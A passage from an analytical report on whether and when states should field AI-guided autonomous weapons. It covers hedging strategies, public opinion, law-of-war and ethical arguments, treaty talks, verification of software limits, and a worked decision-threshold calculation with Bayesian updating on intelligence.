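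A waiting state would keep a small team that builds prototypes and tries to defeat them. The team would learn what an AI-guided drone can do, what disrupts it and what signs testing one would leave, so intelligence analysts would know what to look for. The state would also field countermeasures such as jammers, nets, guns and interceptors. These are useful against ordinary drones too, so the money would not be wasted if the rival never fielded anything more advanced. *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles*, an article in the French defence journal Theatrum Belli, argues that law alone will not deter states or individuals from using autonomous weapons, so France needs technical defences as well.

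Stand-by production is the expensive part of waiting. The state would finish and test a design, stock the parts that take longest to get, such as chips, and pay a factory to stay ready. It could also train instructors on prototypes, which counts as experimentation rather than fielding under the Pentagon's definition.

A hedge could shorten the delay considerably. In the earlier example, the state was three years behind its rival because it took one year to notice the weapon and two to build its own. If the hedge cuts the building time to six months, the state is only a year and a half behind. If exercises with prototypes also cut its learning time from three years to two, it is half a year behind. Only better intelligence can shorten the year it took to notice the weapon. Trump's memorandum includes an order that would suit a waiting state, under which the director of national intelligence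 must prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI that threatens American security.

A hedge looks like a weapons programme. The neighbour's analysts would see engineers, test flights, a contract for chips and a factory with an idle production line, just as they would if the state planned to field the weapons next spring. If the neighbour deploys only after its rivals have, it will respond with a hedge of its own, but if it thinks suspicion is enough reason to deploy, it may do so.

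A state can make its hedge look less alarming by spending most of the money on interceptors and jammers, which can't take territory, and by not forming combat units around the prototypes. It can also publish its rule, although the neighbour may not believe it. But the preparations that save the most time are often the most alarming. A warehouse of finished drones that need only a software update would cut the delay to days, but no neighbour would regard it as research.

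### Would voters let a government wait?

A democracy may find it hard to wait if its voters want to match every rival. The evidence on this is old, and most of it comes from the United States. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that a majority opposed autonomous weapons. Those who weren't sure leaned towards caution, she recalls in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Her *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) reports that people in the military, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed.

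Horowitz suspected that the answers depended on the question. He ran a survey experiment, in which different groups answered versions of Carpenter's question that described different circumstances. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Opposition also weakened when the weapons were more useful to the military than the alternatives.

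This finding is less damaging to the deployment condition than it looks, because it concerns developing a weapon in response to a rival's development, which the condition allows. It does not show whether voters would want to field a weapon when a rival has only begun research. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz describing the effect more broadly, saying that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are "developing and deploying the technology". An experiment could settle the matter by telling one group that a rival is developing the weapon and another that the rival has issued it to its troops, then asking both whether their own country should field it.

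Public opinion may also have changed since the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar. Even a clear majority against waiting would show only that waiting is unpopular, which is a problem for politicians but not evidence of what military AI a neighbouring state has.

### Too late, too hidden, too easy to game

Critics of the deployment condition say that proof comes too late. They can cite Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who said in November 2026 that the United States was "caught flat-footed" by drone warfare in Ukraine. But the Americans had the evidence, because Russia and Ukraine were using drones in plain view. According to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, Michael's explanation was "we just didn't imagine it". A state that followed the condition and kept a serious hedge would have started preparing much sooner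 than the Pentagon did.

Michael also said that the United States made about 1,000 drones under the previous administration and now has a stockpile of about 500,000. The first figure counts production and the second counts stock, and he has an interest in making his predecessors look bad. Ukraine expects to build eight to ten million this year, so the United States is still far behind. Even so, the increase shows that a rich country can build up stocks fairly quickly once it decides to. But the United States did this while nobody was attacking it, and a country whose factories were being bombed could not count on doing the same.

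Another objection is that rivals hide what they have. Fielding is harder to hide than research, because crews have to train with the weapon, mechanics have to maintain it and suppliers have to deliver it. But states have hidden whole weapons programmes before, as a later section describes. The hardest case to detect is still a software update that makes an existing fleet autonomous. Defenders of the condition could accept a large fleet, together with successful tests of the new software on the same model, as good evidence of fielding. This would weaken the condition, since nobody would have seen a unit with the autonomous version, but much less than accepting any report of research would.

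*Biblioveille SALA*, a French defence ministry reading list on autonomous weapons, traces Western worry to a lack of information about what Russia and other military powers have built and, above all, how they plan to use it. A government that lacks this information has a strong case for spending more on intelligence, and fielding its own weapon would not reveal Russia's plans.

A rival can also get around the threshold, for example by putting 300 autonomous drones in an "experimental" brigade on the border and saying that it has fielded nothing. The waiting state can counter this by judging a unit by what it could do in a war next week, whatever it is called. If the brigade has trained crews, ammunition and working drones, it counts as deployed. A rival that goes without all of these to stay below the threshold also keeps its army from learning to use the weapon.

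The state's own government can also abuse the rule, and this may be more common. A minister who wants the weapon can treat its appearance in a rival's parade as proof of deployment, or leak one alarming report and keep the doubtful ones secret. To make this harder, a government could list in advance the evidence of deployment it would accept and have legislators with access to the intelligence check claims against the list. The list would have to stay secret, or the rival would learn what to hide. Voters would then have to trust the legislators, who may want the weapon as much as the minister does.

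Waiting is hardest to defend for a small country next to a belligerent neighbour that already has a large drone fleet. Such a country could lose its factories on the first day of a war, so a plan to build weapons later would be of little use. It would need interceptors in place, finished weapons in storage and trained crews nearby, and its neighbour could hardly distinguish those preparations from deployment.

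## The case for refusing some systems whatever rivals do, and for agreed limits

Suppose the government waits, and two years later its intelligence service has photographs of the neighbour's infantry training with drones that can find and kill soldiers without an operator's approval. Under the deployment condition, the government may now field the same weapon. People who would refuse some systems outright think it still may not, because using the weapon would be wrong even if it were necessary, just as poisoning a town's water would be wrong even if the enemy had done it first.

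Most people who argue for refusing a weapon also want a treaty, so that rivals give it up too. A state needs its rivals' agreement for mutual limits, but it can refuse a weapon on its own. If treaty talks fail, the moral objection to the weapon is no stronger or weaker than before.

### Duties that an enemy's crimes don't cancel

The law of war already protects civilians in this unconditional way. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions to spare them, and avoid attacks that would do them disproportionate harm. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), one side's violations don't release the other from these duties, so a government may not shell a hospital because its neighbour shelled one. The rule isn't quite universal. The United States never joined the protocol, though it accepts many of the same duties. Britain joined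 in 1998 but kept a right to take otherwise forbidden measures against an enemy that deliberately attacks its civilians.

States have often made their refusal of a weapon depend on what their rivals do. When they banned the use of poison gas in 1925, many reserved the right to use it in retaliation, so for them the ban was a promise not to use gas first. The treaties of the 1990s on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines have no such exception, so their members promise to refuse these weapons whatever their rivals do. In 2025, however, five states that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave the mine treaty, which Russia never joined, because of the threat they faced from Russia.

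An army's duties to civilians govern how it fights, and they don't rule out military AI as such. A rival's strength can affect what these duties allow, because the proportionality test compares the harm to civilians with the military advantage of the attack, and stopping a more dangerous enemy is a larger advantage. But using a weapon that can't be aimed at soldiers rather than civilians is unlawful, whatever weapons a rival has.

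Under Article 36, members of the 1977 protocol must also determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Only a minority have publicly described a regular procedure for this. The Pentagon's own rules require a legal review. None of these reviews covers whether a rival has the weapon.

A lawyer can review a weapon only if somebody can predict what it will do, and the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks unpredictability is the main problem with autonomous weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the Red Cross contrasts these weapons with a bullet, whose path a soldier can foresee. According to A News, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where.

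The share of a drone's attacks that hit civilians depends on where it flies as well as on its error rate. Suppose a drone recognizes 90% of the military vehicles it sees, mistakes 0.5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and attacks everything it takes to be military. On a stretch of front with one civilian vehicle for each military one, about one attack in 180 hits civilians. Over a town with 200 civilian vehicles for each military one, more than half of its attacks hit civilians, even though the software and its error rate are the same. A reviewer who approves this drone without limiting where it may fly can't predict what share of its attacks will hit civilians, and a software update may change the error rate next month.

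### The argument from respect

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that a weapon could pass every legal test and still be one that an army shouldn't use. He accepts that autonomous weapons may very reliably tell military from civilian objects in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on artillery, where there are few civilians and the targets look distinctive. Even there, he worries about enemies who can no longer fight. A warship so badly damaged that its whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat is an illegitimate target, but it can look the same on radar as a ship in fighting order.

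Sparrow also rejects the standard, used by Luckey and others, that a machine is acceptable if it kills fewer civilians than soldiers would. He argues that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. That is true of negligence, but the lower rate still spares one civilian for every ten combatants killed. Sparrow grants that anyone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths will find the case for the machines easier to accept.

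His own objection starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat the people we attack as people. A soldier who decides to shoot has at least considered whether the man in front of her is a fair target, but if a machine picks him, it seems that nobody has considered it.

Sparrow sees a problem with the argument that autonomous weapons fail to respect the people they kill. A machine without a mind is a tool, so the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If using these weapons can be compatible with respect, it is hard to see why using a drone that chooses among targets could not be.

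So Sparrow falls back on convention. Mutilating a dead soldier causes no suffering, yet almost everyone thinks it is a crime, because shared understandings settle what counts as an insult to someone's humanity. He thinks most people feel the same about sending a machine to kill, and that this shared feeling makes it disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", though still strong enough to justify a treaty.

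The weakness matters here because conventions can change when rivals arm. In Horowitz's survey experiment, Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they feared that others were developing them. If public revulsion decides what respect requires, and revulsion fades once a rival has the weapon, then Sparrow's objection depends on what rivals do. He could reply that people sometimes support things they still consider shameful. Horowitz asked about support, so his results don't show whether his respondents had stopped considering such killing disrespectful.

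### Which weapons the refusal covers

A News reports that the Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to regulate other autonomous systems.

The drones in the photographs are on both lists. Neither list includes automatic guns that shoot down missiles or interceptors that attack uncrewed drones, provided that their operators can predict and control them. Sparrow's definition of "autonomous" weapons excludes the Phalanx gun because it covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why.

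Drones that hunt tanks are the hard case. The Red Cross would allow them under restrictions because the target is a vehicle. But Sparrow's argument concerns the people a weapon kills, so it seems to cover the tank's crew too. It would be odd if being targeted by a machine were an insult to a soldier's humanity when he was on foot but not when he was driving a tank. A better reason for the Red Cross to distinguish vehicles from people is that software can recognize a tank much more easily than it can tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender.

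Decision-support systems fall outside all three positions, but they are still disputed. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and experts at a UN meeting in June 2026 considered options from voluntary pledges to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, but did not agree on any of them. Such a ban would cover Maven, which humans supervise. Supporters of a ban worry about automation bias, people's tendency to stop questioning a machine they work with, which could lead an officer to approve each target without really judging it.

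The government with the hostile neighbour could therefore refuse the drones in the photographs and still field interceptors, jammers, guns, decision-support software, drones that a pilot steers and perhaps drones that hunt tanks. It would give up the ability to attack infantry with drones when jamming cuts the pilot's link. That could be a considerable military disadvantage, since drones that chase individual soldiers have been among the main weapons in Ukraine.

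### If refusing means losing

A state that refuses a useful weapon may lose to a belligerent neighbour that doesn't, and the neighbour may then rule people whom a less scrupulous government would have kept safer. Sparrow raises the question of sacrificing military advantage but leaves it open, saying that philosophers may have little to contribute. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, had offered a relevant argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), about what he called, after Churchill, a "supreme emergency".

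Walzer thought that soldiers must respect the rights of civilians even when doing so makes victory harder, with one exception. A political community may violate those rights if it faces an imminent and exceptionally terrible danger that nothing else will avert. His example is the British bombing of German cities. Bombers were almost the only means Britain had of hurting Germany for a time after the fall of France, and a Nazi victory would have been a catastrophe for civilization. Walzer thought that this might have justified attacks on civilians early in the war. But that justification ended once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting and Germany was no longer about to win, and the British did most of the bombing after that.

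People who cite the danger of losing a war can't always use this exception to justify military AI, because Walzer did not think ordinary defeat was enough. A state at risk of losing a province or a war of choice overseas would not qualify, but a small state facing conquest and massacre might. The weapon must also be likely to prevent the disaster, and a government that has interceptors and piloted drones would have to show that they couldn't prevent it. Any government can claim an emergency, so outsiders need to check the claim, just as they need to check claims about who is belligerent.

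Walzer's emergency must also be imminent, and by then a state has no time to design a drone and train its crews. A government that wants to be able to use the exception therefore has to prepare in peacetime, when no emergency exists. It could do this with a hedge, but it would then be refusing the weapon only until it faced destruction, and the neighbour would see the preparations.

Walzer's exception may also be too strict for this case. He devised it to excuse the deliberate killing of civilians, which is about as bad as anything in war. If a drone attacks only enemy soldiers, and the wrong is the disrespect of letting a machine choose among them, then a smaller danger might outweigh that wrong. Someone who thinks the disrespect is as bad as murdering civilians can refuse such drones until a supreme emergency, but Sparrow's appeal to convention gives little support for ranking it that high.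 Refusal is much better supported for weapons that can't reliably spare civilians, since they wrong the people whose rights Walzer was writing about.

### Mutual limits and the prisoner's dilemma

A state gives up less by refusing a weapon if its rival refuses it too, but mutual limits are hard to secure. In February 2026, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, the organisers offered governments a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing and openness about how armies use AI to make decisions. Fewer than half of the countries represented signed it, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026). China declined, as did the United States, which had signed earlier commitments. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face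 a "prisoner's dilemma".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither did. Suppose the government scores 4 points a year if it alone has the weapon, 3 if neither side has it, 2 if both do and 1 if only the neighbour does, and the neighbour scores the same way. The government gains by arming whether the neighbour holds back (4 instead of 3) or arms (2 instead of 1). The same is true for the neighbour, so both arm and score 2, when each could have scored 3 if neither had armed.

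Rival states can keep an agreement not to field a weapon because they deal with each other year after year, so each can respond if the other cheats. Suppose both sides promise not to field the weapon, and each will arm as soon as it catches the other cheating. Compared with keeping the promise, a state that cheats gains a point a year until the other side notices, and loses a point a year after that. Over ten years, a state caught after one year ends up 8 points behind, while one caught after six years ends up 2 points ahead. The promise can therefore hold if inspectors catch violations early compared with how far ahead governments plan, even if they don't catch every violation at once.

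The calculation fails if a single surprise attack could win the war, because the cheater would then face no consequences in later years. Mutual limits are therefore least stable for weapons like the one Luckey imagines, which decides an invasion in hours, and more stable for weapons that give a modest advantage in a long war.

Brekelmans's comparison also fits a ban on a weapon better than it fits the A Coruña text. Testing a drone properly takes time, but it mostly helps the army that does it, because an untested drone might attack that army's own trucks. A state therefore loses little by testing its weapons when its rival doesn't. Governments that wouldn't sign even that text either thought speed matters more than reliability, as Hegseth does, or didn't want outside scrutiny of their armed forces.

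Russia, the rival that European governments fear most, was also absent from the summit. The organisers left it out because of its invasion of Ukraine, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* explains, and Russian diplomats have called the whole process "destructive". Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### What the Geneva conference agreed

Russia belongs to the CCW, where any of the 128 members can block a decision. Before the review conference in November 2026, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the mandate, then drafted a plan for fifteen days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028, leading to a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude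 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how little of this survived the final night. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he isn't neutral, but he follows the drafts closely. At around two in the morning on 21 November, the text was an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said in the corridors that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"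 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The expert group's final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The group can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open". But Russia or the United States can block such a protocol at any point by withholding consent.

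China's position is less clear. Just Security notes that China publicly supports a binding instrument and voted for the UN resolution on military AI that the United States and Russia opposed, but expects it to be cautious about limits on its own advantages. China can support a treaty at little risk while Russia and the United States are sure to block it, so its votes are weak evidence of what it would sign.

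The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, in the UN General Assembly or a conference of willing states, where no single country has a veto. Campaigners did this with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty might strengthen the public revulsion that Sparrow's argument relies on. It would do little for the government with the hostile neighbour unless the neighbour joined, and the departures from the mine treaty suggest that some members would leave when they felt threatened.

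### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Rivals can also make promises to each other without a treaty. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached a wider agreement.

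The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the understanding in two ways. He first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. He then says that the two governments agree not to start any major military operation unless a human takes part. The first promise would rule out autonomous weapons, but the second would let thousands of drones choose their own targets once a human had ordered an invasion.

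The Chinese account is narrower in a different way, since it does not mention military operations. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". That phrase could cover weapons, but it could equally be about chatbots or a laboratory accident. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding was not in any written statement after the talks. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

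Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* rightly asks whether the promise would require a commander to confirm each strike, or whether approving a whole operation would be enough. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has answered. Without an answer, neither could tell whether the other's drones had broken the promise.

The Biden pledge is a better model because it covers a single decision that each government already wants to keep in human hands. It needs little checking, since a state that automates its nuclear launches endangers itself. Autonomous drones, by contrast, help the state that cheats, so a promise to limit them does little good unless each side has some chance of catching the other cheating.

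Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, but it may still be useful. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he has been setting up a dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng through which each side can warn the other about AI threats. A channel like this could stop a malfunctioning drone from starting a war, even if it puts no limit on drones.

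### Checking a promise about software

Inspectors can't count autonomous drones the way they count missiles and bombers, because the autonomy is in the software and the same drone can fly with or without it. That is why the NSCAI commissioners and Ferguson both thought a ban unenforceable. But they were thinking mostly of inspectors reading code, and people who work on arms control have considered other methods. What a method can detect depends on whether the treaty forbids having autonomous weapons or only using them.

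The most direct way to check a ban on possessing drones that can attack without approval is to read their code. An inspector would pick drones at random from a depot, copy their software and look for a mode that allows such attacks. This could find the mode in those drones on that day, but it would miss a version that the owner keeps on a server and installs later. Governments would also resist these inspections, with good reason, because anyone who knows how a drone recognizes a tank can work out how to hide a tank from it.

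Inspectors could check whether a state had changed its approved software without reading the code. A computer can turn any program into a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if someone alters one line of the program. A state could deposit the hashes of its approved software with an international body, and inspectors could check that the software on drones in the field matches. But inspectors can't tell from a hash what the software does, so someone would have to examine the approved version at least once.

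A ban on use calls for evidence about attacks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, including what the operator saw and ordered, and deposit a hash of each record with a treaty organisation. The organisation could demand the record after a suspicious strike, and if the state had edited it, the hash wouldn't match. This could expose attacks that nobody approved, and a missing record would be suspicious. The records could not show whether the operator thought about the target or simply pressed the button, and they would reveal nothing about weapons that a state was saving for a surprise attack. A state could also fake a record from the start, though it would have to fake one for every illegal attack and make the fakes consistent with any witness accounts and satellite images.

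Some evidence that a state is using autonomous weapons can be gathered without its cooperation. If drones keep hitting moving vehicles after jammers have cut their links, software is probably guiding them over the last stretch. Investigators can then look for computers and code in the wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Observers at an exercise could also cut a drone's link and watch whether it attacks anyway. But in war this method detects use only after people have died, and at an exercise it would miss any autonomous mode that the owner had switched off.

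Treaty makers could also limit something that outsiders can see, for example by banning explosive-carrying drones below a certain size, because small, cheap ones are the most suitable for hunting people in large numbers. Satellites, factory visits and captured drones would help detect violations. But the ban would also cover piloted drones, and Ukraine would never accept that while Russia is attacking.

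Engineers could instead build drones that physically can't fire without a coded signal from an operator, so that inspectors would check a circuit rather than a program. But these drones couldn't fire once the enemy jammed the signal, and jamming is the main reason armies want autonomous drones.

Checks also work only if states accept them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Even with every check described here, a state could stockpile piloted drones, pass each inspection and install autonomous software the night before it attacked. A government that fears this needs interceptors and jammers ready before the attack, and even the limits proposed by the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would allow them.

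## How much evidence should be enough: a worked calculation

A government will seldom be certain about its neighbour's weapons, even with spies and inspectors, so it has to decide how sure it must be before it fields its own. Doctors face a similar problem when a diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and quick action matters. But they want to be almost certain that a spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

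The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*. The same formula works for weapons. The illustration below is this report's own and uses invented numbers.

### The formula

Suppose the government can either adopt an AI weapon now or wait and adopt it as soon as the neighbour has fielded one. The better choice depends on four quantities:

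- p is the chance that the neighbour fields the weapon whatever the government does, including the chance that it already has.
- L is the delay loss from having to catch up.
- C is the cost of adopting, in money and accidents, minus any good the weapon does even if the neighbour never fields one.
- E is the provocation effect, the average harm from pushing a neighbour into fielding a weapon that it would otherwise have left alone.

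L, C and E have to be in the same units, so the government must decide how to weigh lives against money before it does the calculation.

If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the neighbour fields the weapon, in which case it suffers L and then pays C. Waiting therefore costs p(L + C) on average. If it adopts now, it pays C for certain. There is also a chance of 1 − p that the neighbour would not otherwise have fielded the weapon, and in that case the government suffers E on average. Adopting now therefore costs C + (1 − p)E. The two choices cost the same when p equals

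p* = (C + E) / (L + C + E)

The government should adopt military AI if p is above this threshold and wait if p is below it. In the medical version, L is the benefit of treating a sick patient and C + E is the harm of treating a healthy one.

If C is 10, E is 15 and L is 75, the threshold is 25/100, or 0.25. At that probability, both choices have an expected loss of 21.25. With these numbers, the government should adopt once it thinks the neighbour is more than 25% likely to field the weapon, which is well short of proof.

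If prototypes and stand-by factories cut L from 75 to 25 at almost no cost, the threshold for adopting rises to 25/50, or 0.5. If this hedge costs 2, the threshold is 0.46, and hedging is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.04, since it saves 50 if the neighbour fields the weapon. With these numbers, the government should do nothing if p is below 4%, hedge if it is between 4% and 46%, and adopt above that. A hedge that alarms the neighbour does harm beyond its budget, so the range in which hedging is best would be narrower.

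### Updating on evidence

Suppose the government knows only that its neighbour is "investigating" AI weapons, and puts p at 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, how far it should revise p when it gets new evidence depends on how much likelier that evidence is if the neighbour is fielding the weapon than if it isn't. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on the theorem, describes the method in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analysts estimated only this ratio for each new piece of evidence, and a computer multiplied it by the previous odds.

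A probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. If the neighbour then parades an AI drone, and a parade is twice as likely when the neighbour is fielding the weapon as when it is not, the odds become 2 to 9 and p rises to 0.18. The government should still wait. If an ally instead recovers a crashed drone whose software picks its own targets, and this is 50 times as likely when the neighbour is fielding the weapon, the odds become 50 to 9 and p rises to 0.85. The government should then adopt even if it has a hedge.

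The advice here doesn't depend on analysts agreeing on exact ratios, which critics told Zlotnick would never happen. Starting from 0.1, any ratio above 3 raises p above 0.25 and any ratio above 9 raises it above 0.5, so analysts who disagree about whether the crashed drone's ratio should be 20 or 100 would give the same advice.

Zlotnick found in testing that the estimates can still go wrong in several ways. One is to treat "not fielding" as a single possibility. In his example, a great power moves troops to the border of a small country it has been threatening. If it is not going to invade, it is probably trying to frighten the country into giving way, and it would move troops for that purpose too. The troop movements are then almost no evidence of whether it will invade. Similarly, a neighbour that wants to look stronger than it is would parade a drone that doesn't work, so the ratio for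 a parade may be close to 1.

Another mistake is to forget that a report can be false. Suppose that a crashed drone of this kind would turn up half the time if the neighbour is fielding the weapon and 1% of the time if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 50. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the source is a fraud who would have produced the report either way. The ratio then falls from 50 to about 5, and p rises only to 0.36. That is enough to justify adopting without a hedge but not with one. A small doubt about the source can therefore matter more than the details of the drone, so the government should focus on getting the wreckage into its own laboratory.

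Evidence also goes out of date. Zlotnick points out that Soviet assurances about Cuba in the summer of 1962 could not bind Moscow forever, because governments change their minds. For AI weapons, this is especially true of reassuring evidence, because a software update can make last year's inspection of a drone worthless.

### When intelligence finds nothing

Suppose the government puts p at 0.5 and searches the neighbour's units for AI weapons, and that a neighbour that has fielded the weapon would hide it successfully 70% of the time. Out of 100 such cases, the neighbour has the weapon in 50 and hides it in 35 of them. In the other 50 there is nothing to find. So the search finds nothing in 85 cases, and the neighbour has the weapon in 35 of these, or 41%. If the search finds nothing, the government should therefore lower p from 0.5 to 0.41.

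The fall from 0.5 to 0.41 is small because the search is poor. If the neighbour could hide the weapon only 10% of the time, finding nothing would cut p to 0.09. Five independent searches that found nothing would cut p to 0.14, but repeated searches are probably not independent. An arsenal that was in a tunnel last year is probably still there, so later searches would miss it for the same reason as the first.

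*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only data centres and chips leave much physical trace and the research needs relatively few chips. Fielded drones also need depots and trained crews. A government that finds no sign of covert research therefore has very little evidence that a rival isn't doing it, though finding no sign of fielded drones is somewhat stronger evidence that the rival has none.

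A search that finds nothing can never raise p, although governments sometimes reason as if it did. Stern and Wiener (2006) describe in *Precaution Against Terrorism* how the American and British governments shifted the burden of proof before the invasion of Iraq, so that Saddam Hussein had to show that he had no banned weapons. A neighbouring state accused of having autonomous software could hardly meet that demand, because it can't prove that no copy exists on any server.

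The neighbour's ability to hide weapons matters through its effect on L. The formula assumes that the government notices when the neighbour fields the weapon. Suppose instead that the government discovers a hidden arsenal only when the attack comes, and that the surprise raises its loss from 75 to 200. If the neighbour can hide the weapon 70% of the time, the average L is 162.5 and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.13, so the neighbour's secrecy is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

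### Where belligerence enters

The neighbour's belligerence also matters mainly through its effect on L, because being behind is dangerous only if the rival may attack. If losing a war counts as a loss of 500, and a neighbour with AI weapons would have a 15% chance of attacking and winning before the government caught up, L is 75. For a friendly neighbour with a 1% chance, L is 5 and the threshold is 0.83. The government could therefore reasonably respond to a parade or a wrecked drone from a hostile neighbour and ignore the same evidence from a friendly one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly counts hostility as part of the value of winning in its model of a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

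Belligerence may also raise p a little. If belligerent states are one and a half times as likely to field the weapon as others, p goes from 0.1 to 0.14. It would be a mistake to raise p to 0.5 because the neighbour is frightening, since L already accounts for that fear.

A government can also make the opposite error and count the chance of attack twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the medical formula fails in this way when doctors define the disease by the outcome they want to prevent. A government would do the same if it defined p as the chance that the neighbour fields AI drones *and* attacks with them. It would multiply the 10% chance of fielding by the 15% chance of attack and get 0.015. But L already includes the chance of attack, so the danger would look much smaller than it is.

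### What each side has to claim

If p is only 0.1, adopting now makes sense only if L is more than nine times C + E, or 225 here. Luckey could say that losing Taiwan in a few weeks would easily be that bad. It is harder to say this of a delay for the United States itself, which no neighbour threatens to conquer. Advocates of going first could also argue that C is small or negative, as it may be for the drones Ukraine uses to overcome jamming. If the benefit of overcoming jamming outweighs the drones' drawbacks by more than E, Ukraine should field them even if p is zero.

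Or advocates could argue that E is negative, because adoption would persuade the neighbour not to build the weapon. Neighbours that would field it only if the government held back don't count towards p, but the losses they would cause in that case reduce E. If E is −5, the threshold falls to 0.06, and if it is −10 or lower, the government should adopt regardless of the evidence. If instead the neighbour fields the weapon anyway but doesn't attack because the government has it too, that benefit is already part of L.

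During the Cold War, American officials disagreed about whether p or E was large. Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014) reports that Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, thought the Soviet Union built up its forces whether the United States built up or slowed down. If he was right, p was close to 1 and E hardly mattered, since E counts only when the rival would otherwise have held back. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, thought each side's buildup triggered the other's. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly predicts that a state that fields or demonstrates a new AI capability will put pressure on its rivals to match it.

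The case for waiting is the better one when E is large and a hedge can make L small. But the strictest rule for waiting is hard to justify with these numbers. A government that insists on being 85% sure, the confidence it would have after an ally recovered the crashed drone, is acting as if L were about 4, meaning that a delay would do almost no harm. That could be true of software for sorting satellite images, but not of a weapon that might decide an invasion.

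Defenders of the deployment condition can reply that E should include the harm of ending restraint among many states, as in the example of the six rivals, and not only one neighbour's reaction. They can also reply that officials who want a weapon will overestimate p, so a strict rule corrects for their bias. This second reply depends on whether governments usually err in that direction. The American nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) found that the Pentagon had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy.

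The formula can't represent the view that some weapons are wrong whatever their consequences. Setting C to infinity would raise the threshold to 1 and so rule the weapons out, but it would treat them as infinitely harmful rather than wrong in themselves. A government that holds this view can exclude those weapons first and apply the formula to the rest, such as interceptors.

### How far to trust the numbers

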